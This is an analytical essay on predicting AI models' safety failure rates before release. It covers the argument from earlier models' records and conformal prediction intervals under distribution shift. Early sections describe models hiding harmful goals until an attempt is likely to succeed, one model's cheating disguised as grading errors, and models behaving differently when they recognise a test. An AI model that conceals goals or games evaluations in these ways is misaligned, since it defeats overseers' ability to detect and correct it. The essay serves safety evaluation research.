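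Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help in the experiments, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. The failure rate therefore depends on how the customer organises the agents as well as on the model. An evaluator can treat a change in organisation as covariate shift and adjust for it if the reference population includes teams with various arrangements. That adjustment is not possible if the population contains only single agents, because it then does not cover teams, however familiar the model is.

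### The argument from untested situations

Evaluators can look for any of these changes in a new model before its release, but they can't safely find out what it would do with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses the worry that developers will have to get this right the first time. One version concerns the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. A failure there might leave nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith also thinks developers may be able to avoid some versions of that point altogether.

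The argument against relying on earlier models is that they were too weak to achieve harmful goals, even if they had them. A weak model with such goals would gain little by acting on them and would risk being retrained or shut down. It would therefore behave well while it was weak, just like a model without harmful goals. If both kinds of model would produce the same clean record, that record is no evidence about which kind the developer has built.

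The less able earlier models were to conceal harmful goals, the stronger the evidence a clean safety record provides that they had none. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's past models had hidden harmful goals, and then learns that years of use turned up no warning signs. Assume that models without such goals never show these signs. If models with them would also show none 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 9%. If they would show none only 5% of the time, it falls to 0.6%.

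Anthropic relies on the second possibility. In its April 2026 assessment, the company argues that Opus 4.6 and earlier models were not capable enough to hide coherent harmful goals reliably across so much use. On this view, the earlier models' weakness makes their record more informative, because Anthropic would expect to have seen signs of any such goals. The company concludes that its development process tends to produce models without them, at least among models broadly similar to the earlier ones.

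I find no flaw in that reasoning as far as the earlier models are concerned.

Safety evidence from earlier models is harder to apply to a new one. The earlier models may have lacked harmful goals because they could not yet plan far enough ahead to have them. If so, the same training could have a different result in a more capable model. Anthropic partly accepts this. It gave the argument from earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

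### Whether gradual change is enough

One reply is that successive models usually differ by small steps, so each is a reasonable guide to the next. Anthropic used this idea in a 2025 pilot risk report, which based its safety argument on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which the argument would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Mowshowitz sees mostly modest steps between recent Claude models too. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz expects a sudden large jump at some point and doubts that the current assessment method would detect it in advance.

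AI capabilities can exceed a forecast even when they grow steadily. UK AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

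Behaviour can also change abruptly even when ability improves gradually. For example, if a model has a harmful goal, and being caught would set that goal back four times as much as success would advance it, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. If successive versions have chances of 50%, 65%, 78% and 85%, only the fourth makes an attempt.

This example assumes a model that judges its chances well and never slips. In the UK AISI exercise, however, Mythos 5 acted openly enough for investigators to reconstruct what it had done, and it gave poor reasons for its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers. Such failures support Anthropic's expectation that dangerous tendencies will show up before a model can act on them successfully. They also suggest that data from other developers' models can be useful. But models may be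 getting better at concealment. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating first looked to peralice like grading errors, because the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

### Building misaligned models and studying causes

Researchers can also add to the reference population by deliberately training models to misbehave. Anthropic did this and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, which is some evidence that such misalignment would not arise by accident.

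However, the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits its confidence that the findings apply to that model. The models studied now include weak models with harmful goals and strong models that appear to have none, but no strong model with harmful goals. Researchers could test that case more directly by training the newest model to have harmful goals. But a model trained to misbehave might do so differently from one that developed the tendency by accident.

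A more direct approach is to study what causes the behaviour in the new model. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers evidence from a system's properties, such as how much goal-directed reasoning it can do without writing it down. Anthropic also checks training tasks for rewards that could encourage a model to seek power. For Mythos Preview, it reported finding none that scored highly on its criteria. In the same assessment, it acknowledged that its wider review of training tasks did not catch some problems until after the model had trained on those tasks.

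Experiments that change one factor at a time can show whether an old explanation still holds. For example, peralice found that adding a line about testing barely affected one model but sharply reduced cheating in the next, which shows that the earlier relation between test scores and behaviour no longer applies. Such an experiment takes only a few runs on the new model, and evaluators can do it before the model causes harm. However, it cannot reproduce a real opportunity for catastrophe, and a model that recognises the experiment may also respond to that.

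## Putting an interval around the prediction

A forecast that a new model will comply with 12% of harmful requests is hard to use without some idea of how wrong it may be. If the true rate could be 30%, the developer may want more testing before release. Conformal prediction sets the margin of error from the same predictor's errors on models with known rates. The method works with any predictor, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, but it requires exchangeability, which is hard to defend for a frontier model.

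### From past errors to an interval

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives it in four steps. For an evaluator with 80 measured models, they would be:

1. Divide the models into a fitting set of 30 and a calibration set of n = 50.
2. Fit the predictor on the first 30.
3. Predict the rate of each calibration model, record the absolute error and sort the 50 errors.
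4. Predict the new model's rate, then add and subtract the error of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where a is the permitted miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For 90% coverage, a = 0.1 and k = ⌈51 × 0.9⌉ = 46. If the 46th smallest error is 9 points and the prediction is 12%, the interval runs from 3% to 21%.

The proof is short. Call the calibration errors R₁ to Rₙ and the new model's unknown error Rₙ₊₁. The evaluator fitted the predictor on other models, so if these n + 1 models are exchangeable, their errors are too. Assume that no two errors are equal. Then Rₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the true rate exactly when Rₙ₊₁ is no larger than the kth smallest calibration error, which means that its rank among all n + 1 errors is k or lower. Therefore

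P(the interval contains the true rate) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − a

In the example, coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%, and ties can only raise it. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) explains that without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). A bad predictor therefore still gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are wide.

When k is larger than n, the calibration set has no error of that rank, so the half-width is infinite and the interval for a failure rate is 0 to 100%. This happens with eight models and a 90% target, where k is 9. An evaluator who wants separate upper and lower limits, each with half of the permitted miss rate, needs about twice as many models.

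| Coverage | Smallest n, same margin in both directions | Smallest n, separate upper and lower limits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

At these minimum sizes, the largest error in the calibration set determines the width, so one odd model can make the interval nearly useless. The 79 models in the jailbreak study would be too few for a 99% interval even if the evaluator used all of them for calibration and none for fitting.

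An evaluator who worries only about underestimating the risk can record each error as the actual rate minus the predicted rate, then add the error of rank k to the new prediction. This gives an upper limit with the same guarantee, and overestimates no longer widen the margin.

Another way to save data is to refit the predictor once for each model, leaving that model out, so that every model is used for both fitting and calibration. Such leave-one-out methods have a proven coverage of 1 − 2a instead of 1 − a, but Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, note that their coverage in practice is usually close to 1 − a.

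### What the 90% averages over

As Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) point out in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, the coverage is an average over the sets of calibration models an evaluator might happen to have. If the models are independent draws from one population, the true coverage of an interval based on 50 of them has a standard deviation of about 4 points and an 11% chance of being below 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, which Campos and colleagues call reasonable for most purposes, the standard deviation would be about 1 point, but few collections of safety results include even 200 models.

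The interval's coverage is also an average over new models. If one model in ten is of a new kind, a 90% interval could contain the true rate of every ordinary model and miss every model of the new kind.

Evaluators would prefer a guarantee for the particular model they are about to release. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. When models' characteristics vary continuously, no earlier model matches the new one exactly, and without further assumptions, the prediction errors for similar models don't limit how large the error for the new one could be. Lee and colleagues note that without such assumptions, any interval with this guarantee would have to be infinitely wide.

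Coverage can be worst for the riskiest models. Suppose a crude predictor forecasts a 6% compliance rate for every model, while the true rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval is about 1.1% to 10.9%. The most compliant 5% of models all have rates above 10.9%, so the interval misses every one of them. A better predictor would reduce this problem, but the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure that the problem would disappear.

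Calibrating separately within categories, as Campos and colleagues describe, is a partial remedy. An evaluator could set the interval for a new reasoning model using only the errors on earlier reasoning models. The 90% rate would then apply to reasoning models as a group. But each category needs at least nine calibration models, and there are none for a new kind of model.

The guarantee also covers only one outcome at a time. If an evaluator forecasts 20 kinds of misbehaviour with a 90% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 20 intervals will be right only 12% of the time. Dividing each interval's permitted miss rate by 20 raises the chance that all are right to at least 90%, but requires 199 calibration models. The evaluator can use far fewer by recording each calibration model's largest error across the 20 outcomes and applying the rank rule to those errors. However, every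 interval is then as wide as the outcome that is hardest to predict requires, unless the evaluator first rescales the errors.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise that allows a few misses. Here, the evaluator would take the 19th smallest of each calibration model's 20 errors, then use the 46th smallest of the 50 resulting numbers as the half-width. With at least 90% probability, the intervals would contain at least 19 of the new model's 20 outcomes. The outcomes within a model need not be independent, but the models must still be exchangeable.

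### When the developer is the unit

Models from one developer have much in common, and a developer may even train one on another's outputs, so their prediction errors are likely to be similar. If an evaluator has 80 calibration errors, from ten models at each of eight developers, and treats them as independent, they can calculate a 95% interval from the 77th smallest. But if each developer's ten models have nearly the same error, the 80 errors amount to about eight different values, and the 77th smallest comes from the developer with the largest errors. The error for a model from a ninth developer has a 1 in 9 chance of being larger still, so the interval misses about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

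Dunn and colleagues developed conformal methods for data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements on patients. They assume the groups are exchangeable and the cases within each group are independent draws. Their simplest valid method picks one case at random from each group and applies the ordinary rank rule to those cases. For AI, the evaluator would keep one randomly chosen model per developer. The method leaves most of the data unused, and its result depends on which cases are picked. In one simulated dataset with 100 groups, the lower limit of a 90% interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7 across repeated draws.

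Lee and colleagues' method, hierarchical conformal prediction, uses every case. If the calibration set has K developers and developer j has Nⱼ models, the weights are

1 / ((K + 1)Nⱼ) for the error of each model from developer j

1 / (K + 1) for an error of infinity, which stands in for the new developer

The evaluator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the total reaches 1 − a. The error at that point is the half-width of the interval. Each developer counts equally, however many models it has released. If every developer has one model, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

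With eight developers, the infinite error has a weight of 1/9, or 11.1%. The finite errors have a total weight of only 88.9%, which is less than 90%, so the interval is infinite. Adding more models from the same eight developers would not help, because it would only split each developer's weight among more models. The same problem arises with other methods, because any of nine exchangeable developers could have the largest error, and the other eight developers' errors don't limit how large it is.

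The evaluator could accept 80% coverage or find more developers. The jailbreak study had 24 providers, enough for a 90% interval, but a 95% interval would need 19 of them for calibration, leaving five to fit the predictor.

A third option is to average the developers' error distributions without adding the infinite error. Dunn and colleagues recommend this if approximate coverage is acceptable, since it gave the narrowest intervals in their simulations. It always produces a finite interval, but Lee and colleagues' analysis shows that with eight developers, a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, this method covered 76.6% of new cases. Hierarchical conformal prediction covered 85.5%, with intervals 24% wider. With 50 calibration groups, both methods were within 1.5 percentage points of the target.

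The next frontier model is more likely to come from one of the eight developers already covered than from a new one. Dunn and colleagues treat predicting a new case from a known group as a separate task, in which the group's earlier cases determine the interval. Data from other groups can narrow the interval through shrinkage, but a 90% interval still requires at least ten earlier cases from the group itself. The new case must also be exchangeable with those earlier cases, which is doubtful for successive releases.

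*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case between these two, in which a new group has a few results of its own. The infinite error then stands in only for the group's missing results. One simulation had 20 reference groups of 21 observations each, with 10 of the groups used for calibration. Standard hierarchical conformal prediction could not give a finite 95% interval, because the infinite error had a weight of 1/11. The new method could give a finite interval when the new group had at least 14 observations. With 20 observations, its intervals averaged 15.8 in width and covered 95% of cases.

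This method may be more useful if each model is a group and its results on different tasks are the observations. A new model rarely has 14 related models with known failure rates, but an evaluator can test it on 14 tasks. The interval would then apply to the model's result on one more task, not to its overall failure rate.

Mallick and colleagues also assume that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. This would be a problem if the groups were developers, since developers that release many models may also have larger safety teams. A moderate violation may do little harm. In a test on American census data, where the assumption held only approximately, 20 observations from a new area cut the width of 90% intervals for income by 67%, and coverage was still 94%.

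### Calibrating in the direction of extrapolation

The choice of calibration models matters as much as their number. For a frontier forecast, the relevant errors are those the predictor made when it last extrapolated beyond the known models, not its errors on random holdouts.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built their intervals this way. They predict a model's loss, a measure of its error on held-out data, from its size and the amount of training. To forecast expensive training runs from cheap ones, they:

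1. sort the known runs by the computation they used;
2. fit the formula to the cheapest 40%;
3. predict every run above that cut and record the errors on a logarithmic scale;
4. move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, up to a cut at 85%;
5. pool all the errors and find the limits that leave 5% of them outside at each end.

The limits need not be symmetric. If the top 5% of errors are overestimates of more than 0.10 and the bottom 5% are underestimates of more than 0.02, a predicted loss of 2.0 has an interval from 2.0 × e^(−0.10) to 2.0 × e^(0.02), or 1.81 to 2.04. Bryant and Liu warn against the common alternative of refitting the formula to resampled data and reporting the spread of its predictions. That spread measures only the uncertainty in the fit, so it shrinks as data accumulate even if the formula is wrong.

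Their results show why random holdouts can mislead. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, their formula had a typical error of 0.08 on runs held out at random and 0.18 on the tenth of runs that used the most compute. An interval based on the errors from the random holdout would have been much too narrow for those high-compute runs. On four of their nine datasets, however, the error was no higher for the runs that used the most compute.

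Bryant and Liu also tried the method on seven language models trained with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computation as any of the 400 used for fitting. Their formula predicted the losses closely, with narrow intervals. The older Chinchilla formula, a standard in the field, overestimated the losses and gave wider intervals. This is encouraging, but seven models are too few to confirm 90% coverage. If the true coverage were only 70%, and the models were independent, the intervals would still contain all seven losses about 8% of the time.

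The interval still assumes that the next extrapolation will resemble the earlier ones. The formula applies to a fixed architecture, data source and training method, and a new frontier model may change all three. Many of the pooled errors also come from the same runs. With 100 runs, the procedure yields 375 errors from only 60 different runs, and each of the runs that used the most compute appears ten times. The rank rule treats the 375 errors as separate cases, so the proof for split conformal prediction does not apply directly.

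An evaluator could do the same for safety by sorting models by release date or capability and calibrating on back-test errors. The BenchPress back-test included 27 later models. With one error from each, k would be 26 for 90% coverage, so the second-largest error would set the interval's width. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead used errors from other benchmarks for the intervals they checked on 23 benchmarks, so their calibration cases were scores rather than models.

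Even an interval calibrated on back-test errors from ordinary models would have missed the mathematical ability of all five of the first reasoning models. Pairwise judging underestimated that ability by more than four times its typical error for ordinary models of the same period. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to errors on earlier models that resemble the new one, but there were no earlier reasoning models.

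### When only the settings change

Exchangeability can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this with eight small language models on four benchmarks with fixed answer options. Here conformal prediction produces a set of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. They combined three levels of numerical precision for the model's weights with four temperatures, giving 12 combinations. Operators reduce precision to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer.

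They first held the model in use at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, and compared calibrating at those same settings with calibrating at each of the other 11 settings. The table shows average coverage across the eight models.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
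| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which tests commands for mobile phones, the average changes were only a few points.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and, at a temperature of 1, the model gives the wrong one ten times the probability of the correct one. The correct answer then has a probability of 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 100 to 1 and the correct answer's probability falls to 1%. If calibration at a temperature of 1 led to a rule that keeps every answer above 5%, the set would include the correct answer at that temperature but not at 0.5.

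The size of the effect was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, with precision fixed and results averaged over the temperatures in use, worst-case coverage ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction when settings change.

The cases in this experiment are questions, not models, so its figures don't estimate coverage for a new model's failure rate. But the same problem can arise for a new model if it runs at a different setting from the models that supplied the calibration errors. The resulting change can be far larger than a 9-point margin, as the effect of system prompts in the jailbreak study showed.

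Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations raised coverage on MMLU-Pro only to 68.6%. Calibrating separately at each combination and using the most cautious threshold restored coverage to the target in nearly all cases, but made the answer sets larger. For failure rates, the equivalent would be to measure the calibration models at every setting customers may use and report the widest resulting interval. That would multiply the amount of testing, and it still would not cover a setting missing from the calibration data, such as access to a new tool.

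## Correcting for known differences between old and new models

Evaluators often know some of the ways a new model differs from the reference population. It may be a large agent, for example, when most of the earlier models were small chat models. If the predictor has always made bigger errors on large agents, an interval based mostly on chat models will be too narrow. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct for this by giving more weight to errors on the calibration models that most resemble the new one.

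### Weighting errors by the density ratio

Their method, weighted conformal prediction, uses the density ratio w(X), which is how much more common a set of characteristics is among new models than among reference models. If large agents make up 10% of the reference population and 50% of new releases, their density ratio is 5. The evaluator records the calibration errors as in ordinary conformal prediction, then:

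1. adds up the density ratios of the n calibration models and the new model to get a total, W;
2. gives the error on each calibration model i a weight of w(Xᵢ) / W;
3. gives the new model's share, w(Xₙ₊₁) / W, to an error of infinity, because its real error is unknown;
4. adds up the weights from the smallest error to the largest until they reach 1 − a, where a is the permitted miss rate, and uses the error at that point as the half-width of the interval.

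If all the ratios are equal, every error has a weight of 1/(n + 1), and the result is the ordinary conformal interval.

To see why this works, suppose we knew the characteristics and errors of all n + 1 models but not which one is new. Each would be equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, but under covariate shift the probability for model i is w(Xᵢ) / W. So with probability at least 1 − a, the new model's error is no larger than the weighted quantile of all the errors. We don't know the new model's error, but replacing it with infinity can only widen the interval, so the guarantee still holds.

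The guarantee holds only if new models behave as earlier models with the same characteristics did, so that only the distribution of characteristics, P(X), has changed. Any characteristics a new model can have must also have nonzero probability in the reference population. If a new model's characteristics have zero probability there, its density ratio is infinite, it receives 100% of the weight, and the interval is unbounded.

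Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases so that some characteristics became more common than in the calibration data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, because fewer calibration cases had much influence on the result.

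### When the interval has no limit

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². It equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single case has nearly all the weight.

Suppose an evaluator has 40 calibration models: 36 small chat models with a weight of 0.1 each, and four large agents with a weight of 5 each. Only the ratio between the weights matters, and the evaluator would get this 50-to-1 ratio if large agents were 10% of the reference population and about 85% of new releases. The weights add up to 23.6 and their squares to 100.4, so the effective sample size is about 5.5.

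The new model is also a large agent with a weight of 5, which brings the total to 28.6. Its share of the total weight is 5/28.6, or 17%, and the 40 recorded errors have the other 83%. Because 83% is less than 90%, a 90% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 100%.

The infinite interval is correct because the evaluator has only four agents like the new model, and even ordinary conformal prediction needs at least nine comparable models for a finite 90% interval. The 36 chat models can't make up for the shortage because they may be easier to predict than agents, which is why the evaluator is weighting the errors. An 80% interval would be finite, but at least as wide as the largest error on the four agents.

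*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) applies weighted conformal methods to anomaly detection and describes the same problem in small calibration sets. As a few cases come to hold most of the weight, the new case's own share tends to rise.

An evaluator also needs a lot of calibration data to be confident in any particular weighted interval. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) derives bounds on coverage for the calibration set the evaluator actually has, rather than for an average over possible sets. If no density ratio exceeds 4 and the evaluator wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage, one of Pournaderi's general bounds needs at least about 1,100 calibration cases to give a finite interval, and a simpler one needs 9,600.

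A much smaller calibration set can be enough if few of the new cases have large ratios. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one, a ratio of 21. The calibration set is then as informative as one about a fifth of its size, rather than a twenty-first. However, this offers little reassurance to an evaluator whose new model belongs to the subgroup, because 95% intervals can miss every member of the subgroup and still cover 95% of the new population.

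### What clipping hides

Evaluators can avoid very large weights by clipping them, which means replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. If the evaluator in the example clips the weights at 0.6, the total falls from 28.6 to 6.6 and the new model's share falls to 9%. The 90% interval is now finite, but only because the small chat models have 55% of the weight, up from 13%. The evaluator has no more information about large agents, and a reader who sees only the final interval cannot tell this.

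Clipping can be useful when the evaluator accounts for the bias it causes. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) estimates the share of the total weight that clipping removes and raises the target coverage by at least that much. In the example, clipping reduces the total weight of the calibration models by 75%, from 23.6 to 6.0, so the evaluator would have to raise the target from 90% to 165%. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the corrected interval is unbounded.

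The correction is more practical with more data and a milder shift. Wang and Goel tested it on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating at some locations and testing at others. Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 80% target. Weighting brought average coverage close to 80% with or without clipping, but coverage varied least across the 30 trials when the weights were clipped. When they set the clipping limit as high as 40 or 80, coverage again fell well below the target. Large weights can therefore make an interval too narrow as well as too wide, particularly when the evaluator has to estimate them.

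### Estimating the ratio from one new model

Tibshirani and colleagues estimate density ratios with a classifier. The evaluator labels the old cases 0 and the new ones 1, and trains the classifier to estimate the probability p that a case with given characteristics is new. A case's weight is p / (1 − p), so a case with p = 0.8 has a weight of 4. In the test on wing sections, two kinds of classifier both gave 91.0% coverage, but they were trained on nearly 200 new cases.

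A frontier evaluator may have only one new model. With enough characteristics to choose from, a classifier can nearly always find a combination that only that model has. It then sets p, its estimated probability that the model is new, to 1, which makes the weight infinite. This happened in about 2% of cases even in the wing-section test, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped p at 0.99.

A density ratio compares two populations, and an evaluator can't tell from a single new model how common its characteristics are among new models, even with a better classifier. The evaluator has to choose a population for the model, such as all frontier models released in the past year, and assume that the model is a typical member.

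Even then, the estimate may be too rough to use. If six of the ten most recent releases are large agents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of large agents among new models runs from 26% to 88%. With the same 40 calibration models, the new model's share of the weight would be 6% at the lower end and 18% at the upper end, so the 90% prediction interval could be either finite or unbounded.

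*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for this by giving each weight a range and widening the prediction to cover every combination of weights within those ranges. In the paper's experiments, the predictions widened under stronger shifts and narrowed as the sample grew. In the example, the cautious result would be the unbounded interval.

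Ignoring the uncertainty can substantially weaken the coverage guarantee. According to a result that Pournaderi cites, when the true weights average 1, errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most half the average size of the errors. If the evaluator assumes that 60% of new models are large agents and the true share is 85%, guaranteed coverage could fall by as much as 25 percentage points.

Using fewer characteristics makes the ratio easier to estimate but the assumption about behaviour harder to defend. An evaluator who records only whether a model is a large agent assumes that new large agents behave like old ones, even if developers now train them differently.

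Another difficulty is that developers react to safety results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method assumes the new population doesn't depend on the calibration data. The paper also discusses weights for "feedback" shifts, where the new population does depend on that data, but to calculate them an evaluator would need to know how the developer's choices depended on the earlier results.

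### Fixed weights for unknown drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take an approach that needs no density ratio. The evaluator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration model before seeing the data, with higher weights for models that seem more relevant, such as recent ones. The new model has a weight of 1, which again goes to an error of infinity. Coverage is then at least

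1 − a − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σwⱼ)

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping model i with the new model changes the distribution of the list of errors. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the models are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If they are independent but not exchangeable, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between model i's error distribution and the new model's.

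In the proof, an error is "strange" if it is larger than the weighted quantile of all n + 1 errors, so the strange errors have at most a of the total weight. We pick one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and swap the new model into it. If the interval misses the new model, the error in that position must be strange. Without the swap, the chance of picking a strange error would be at most a, and swapping in position i changes the chance that its error is strange by at most dᵢ. Averaging over the positions gives the bound.

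Suppose an evaluator has ten recent models with a distance of 2 points each and 40 older ones with a distance of 20. If every model has a weight of 1, the loss of coverage could be as much as (10 × 2 + 40 × 20) / 51, or 16 points. Reducing the older models' weights to 0.1 lowers this maximum to (10 × 2 + 4 × 20) / 15, or about 7 points. A nominal 90% interval would then have at least 83% coverage, instead of at least 74%.

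The evaluator doesn't know the distances, because each one depends on the distribution of the new model's prediction error, and the reference data contain no errors from the new model's population. Even a full test would give only one draw from that distribution. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, say that the true value of the loss term is typically unknown, and Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, call it hard to estimate or bound. The formula can therefore help the evaluator choose weights and see what the guarantee depends on, but the evaluator can't use it to certify an interval for a particular model.

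Barber and colleagues also consider a sudden change. If each calibration model's weight is 95% of the weight of the next newer one, the loss of coverage is at most 0.95ᵏ, where k is the number of calibration models released since the change. With 20 such models, the loss is at most 36 percentage points. For the first model of a new kind, k is zero and the bound is 100 points, so the method no longer guarantees any coverage. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, no other method could guarantee coverage either for a case that is nothing like the earlier data.

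Fixed weights have worked reasonably well under milder shifts. In data on electricity transfers between two Australian states, they raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 85.2% to 89.0%. A test on the 2020 US presidential election is closer to the evaluator's problem. Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere, giving more weight to counties with similar populations. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when they also weighted the regression. Even with over a thousand counties, similarity weights recovered only about half of the lost coverage or a little more.

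Ulmer and colleagues used similarity weights to predict sets of possible next words in text from language models. They kept the same target for coverage, the share of sets that contain the actual next word, but the coverage they achieved ranged from 83% to 97% across tasks, models and measures of similarity. An evaluator who weights reference models by the similarity of their responses could see comparable variation and would have far fewer cases with which to detect it.

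### Learning from each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about how the population changes by adjusting the interval after every outcome. If aₜ is the miss rate the evaluator permits for release t, the next one is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.1, a miss cuts the permitted rate from 10% to 1%, and each success raises it by 1 point. With 50 calibration models, the interval after a miss would be unbounded, and the one after that would be as wide as the largest recorded error.

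Over T releases, the share of misses will differ from the target by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ), however the population changes. In this example, the bound is 10/T, which guarantees that the share is within 5 percentage points of the target after 200 releases, but only within 50 points after 20.

The method suits settings with frequent outcomes. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices, with a smaller γ of 0.005. Ordinary intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage by the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares in their main results because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

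The method corrects its intervals only after a miss, which is a weakness for frontier models. If the first dangerous model has a failure rate far above its interval, the harm may already have happened by the time the method widens the interval for the next release. A long-run average also counts all misses equally, so an evaluator could meet the 10% target while missing only the most dangerous models. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this average over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee, for cases where the shift is unknown and may be large and abrupt.

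### Concept shift and a margin for the unknown

Weighting can't correct for concept shift, in which models with the same characteristics start to behave differently. The interval's half-width is always either one of the recorded errors or infinity, so if the new model's error is larger than any on record, no choice of weights will produce a finite interval that contains the true rate.

In peralice's honeypot experiment, for example, a forecast based on Fable 5.1 would have been about 26 points too low for Fable 5.2. If the largest calibration error had been 10 points, every finite weighted interval would have missed the true rate.

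An evaluator can still ask how large a shift the interval could withstand. According to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), coverage falls by at most ρ if the calibration models and the new model come from populations separated by a total variation distance of ρ. This bound also covers concept shift, where models with given characteristics behave differently than before. The evaluator can therefore keep coverage at 90% or more by aiming for 90% plus ρ. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, describes the same kind of adjustment.

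With 50 calibration models, the rank of the error that sets the half-width is 51 times the new target, rounded up.

| Shift allowed for | Coverage to aim for | Rank of the error used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 46 |
| 2 points | 92% | 47 |
| 5 points | 95% | 49 |
| 8 points | 98% | 50 |
| 10 points | 100% | None (interval unbounded) |

Allowing for a 5-point shift increases the interval's half-width from the fifth-largest error to the second-largest. If those errors are 9 and 16 points, the range around a 12% forecast widens from 3–21% to 0–28%. Allowing for a 10-point shift would make a finite 90% interval impossible, however many calibration models were used.

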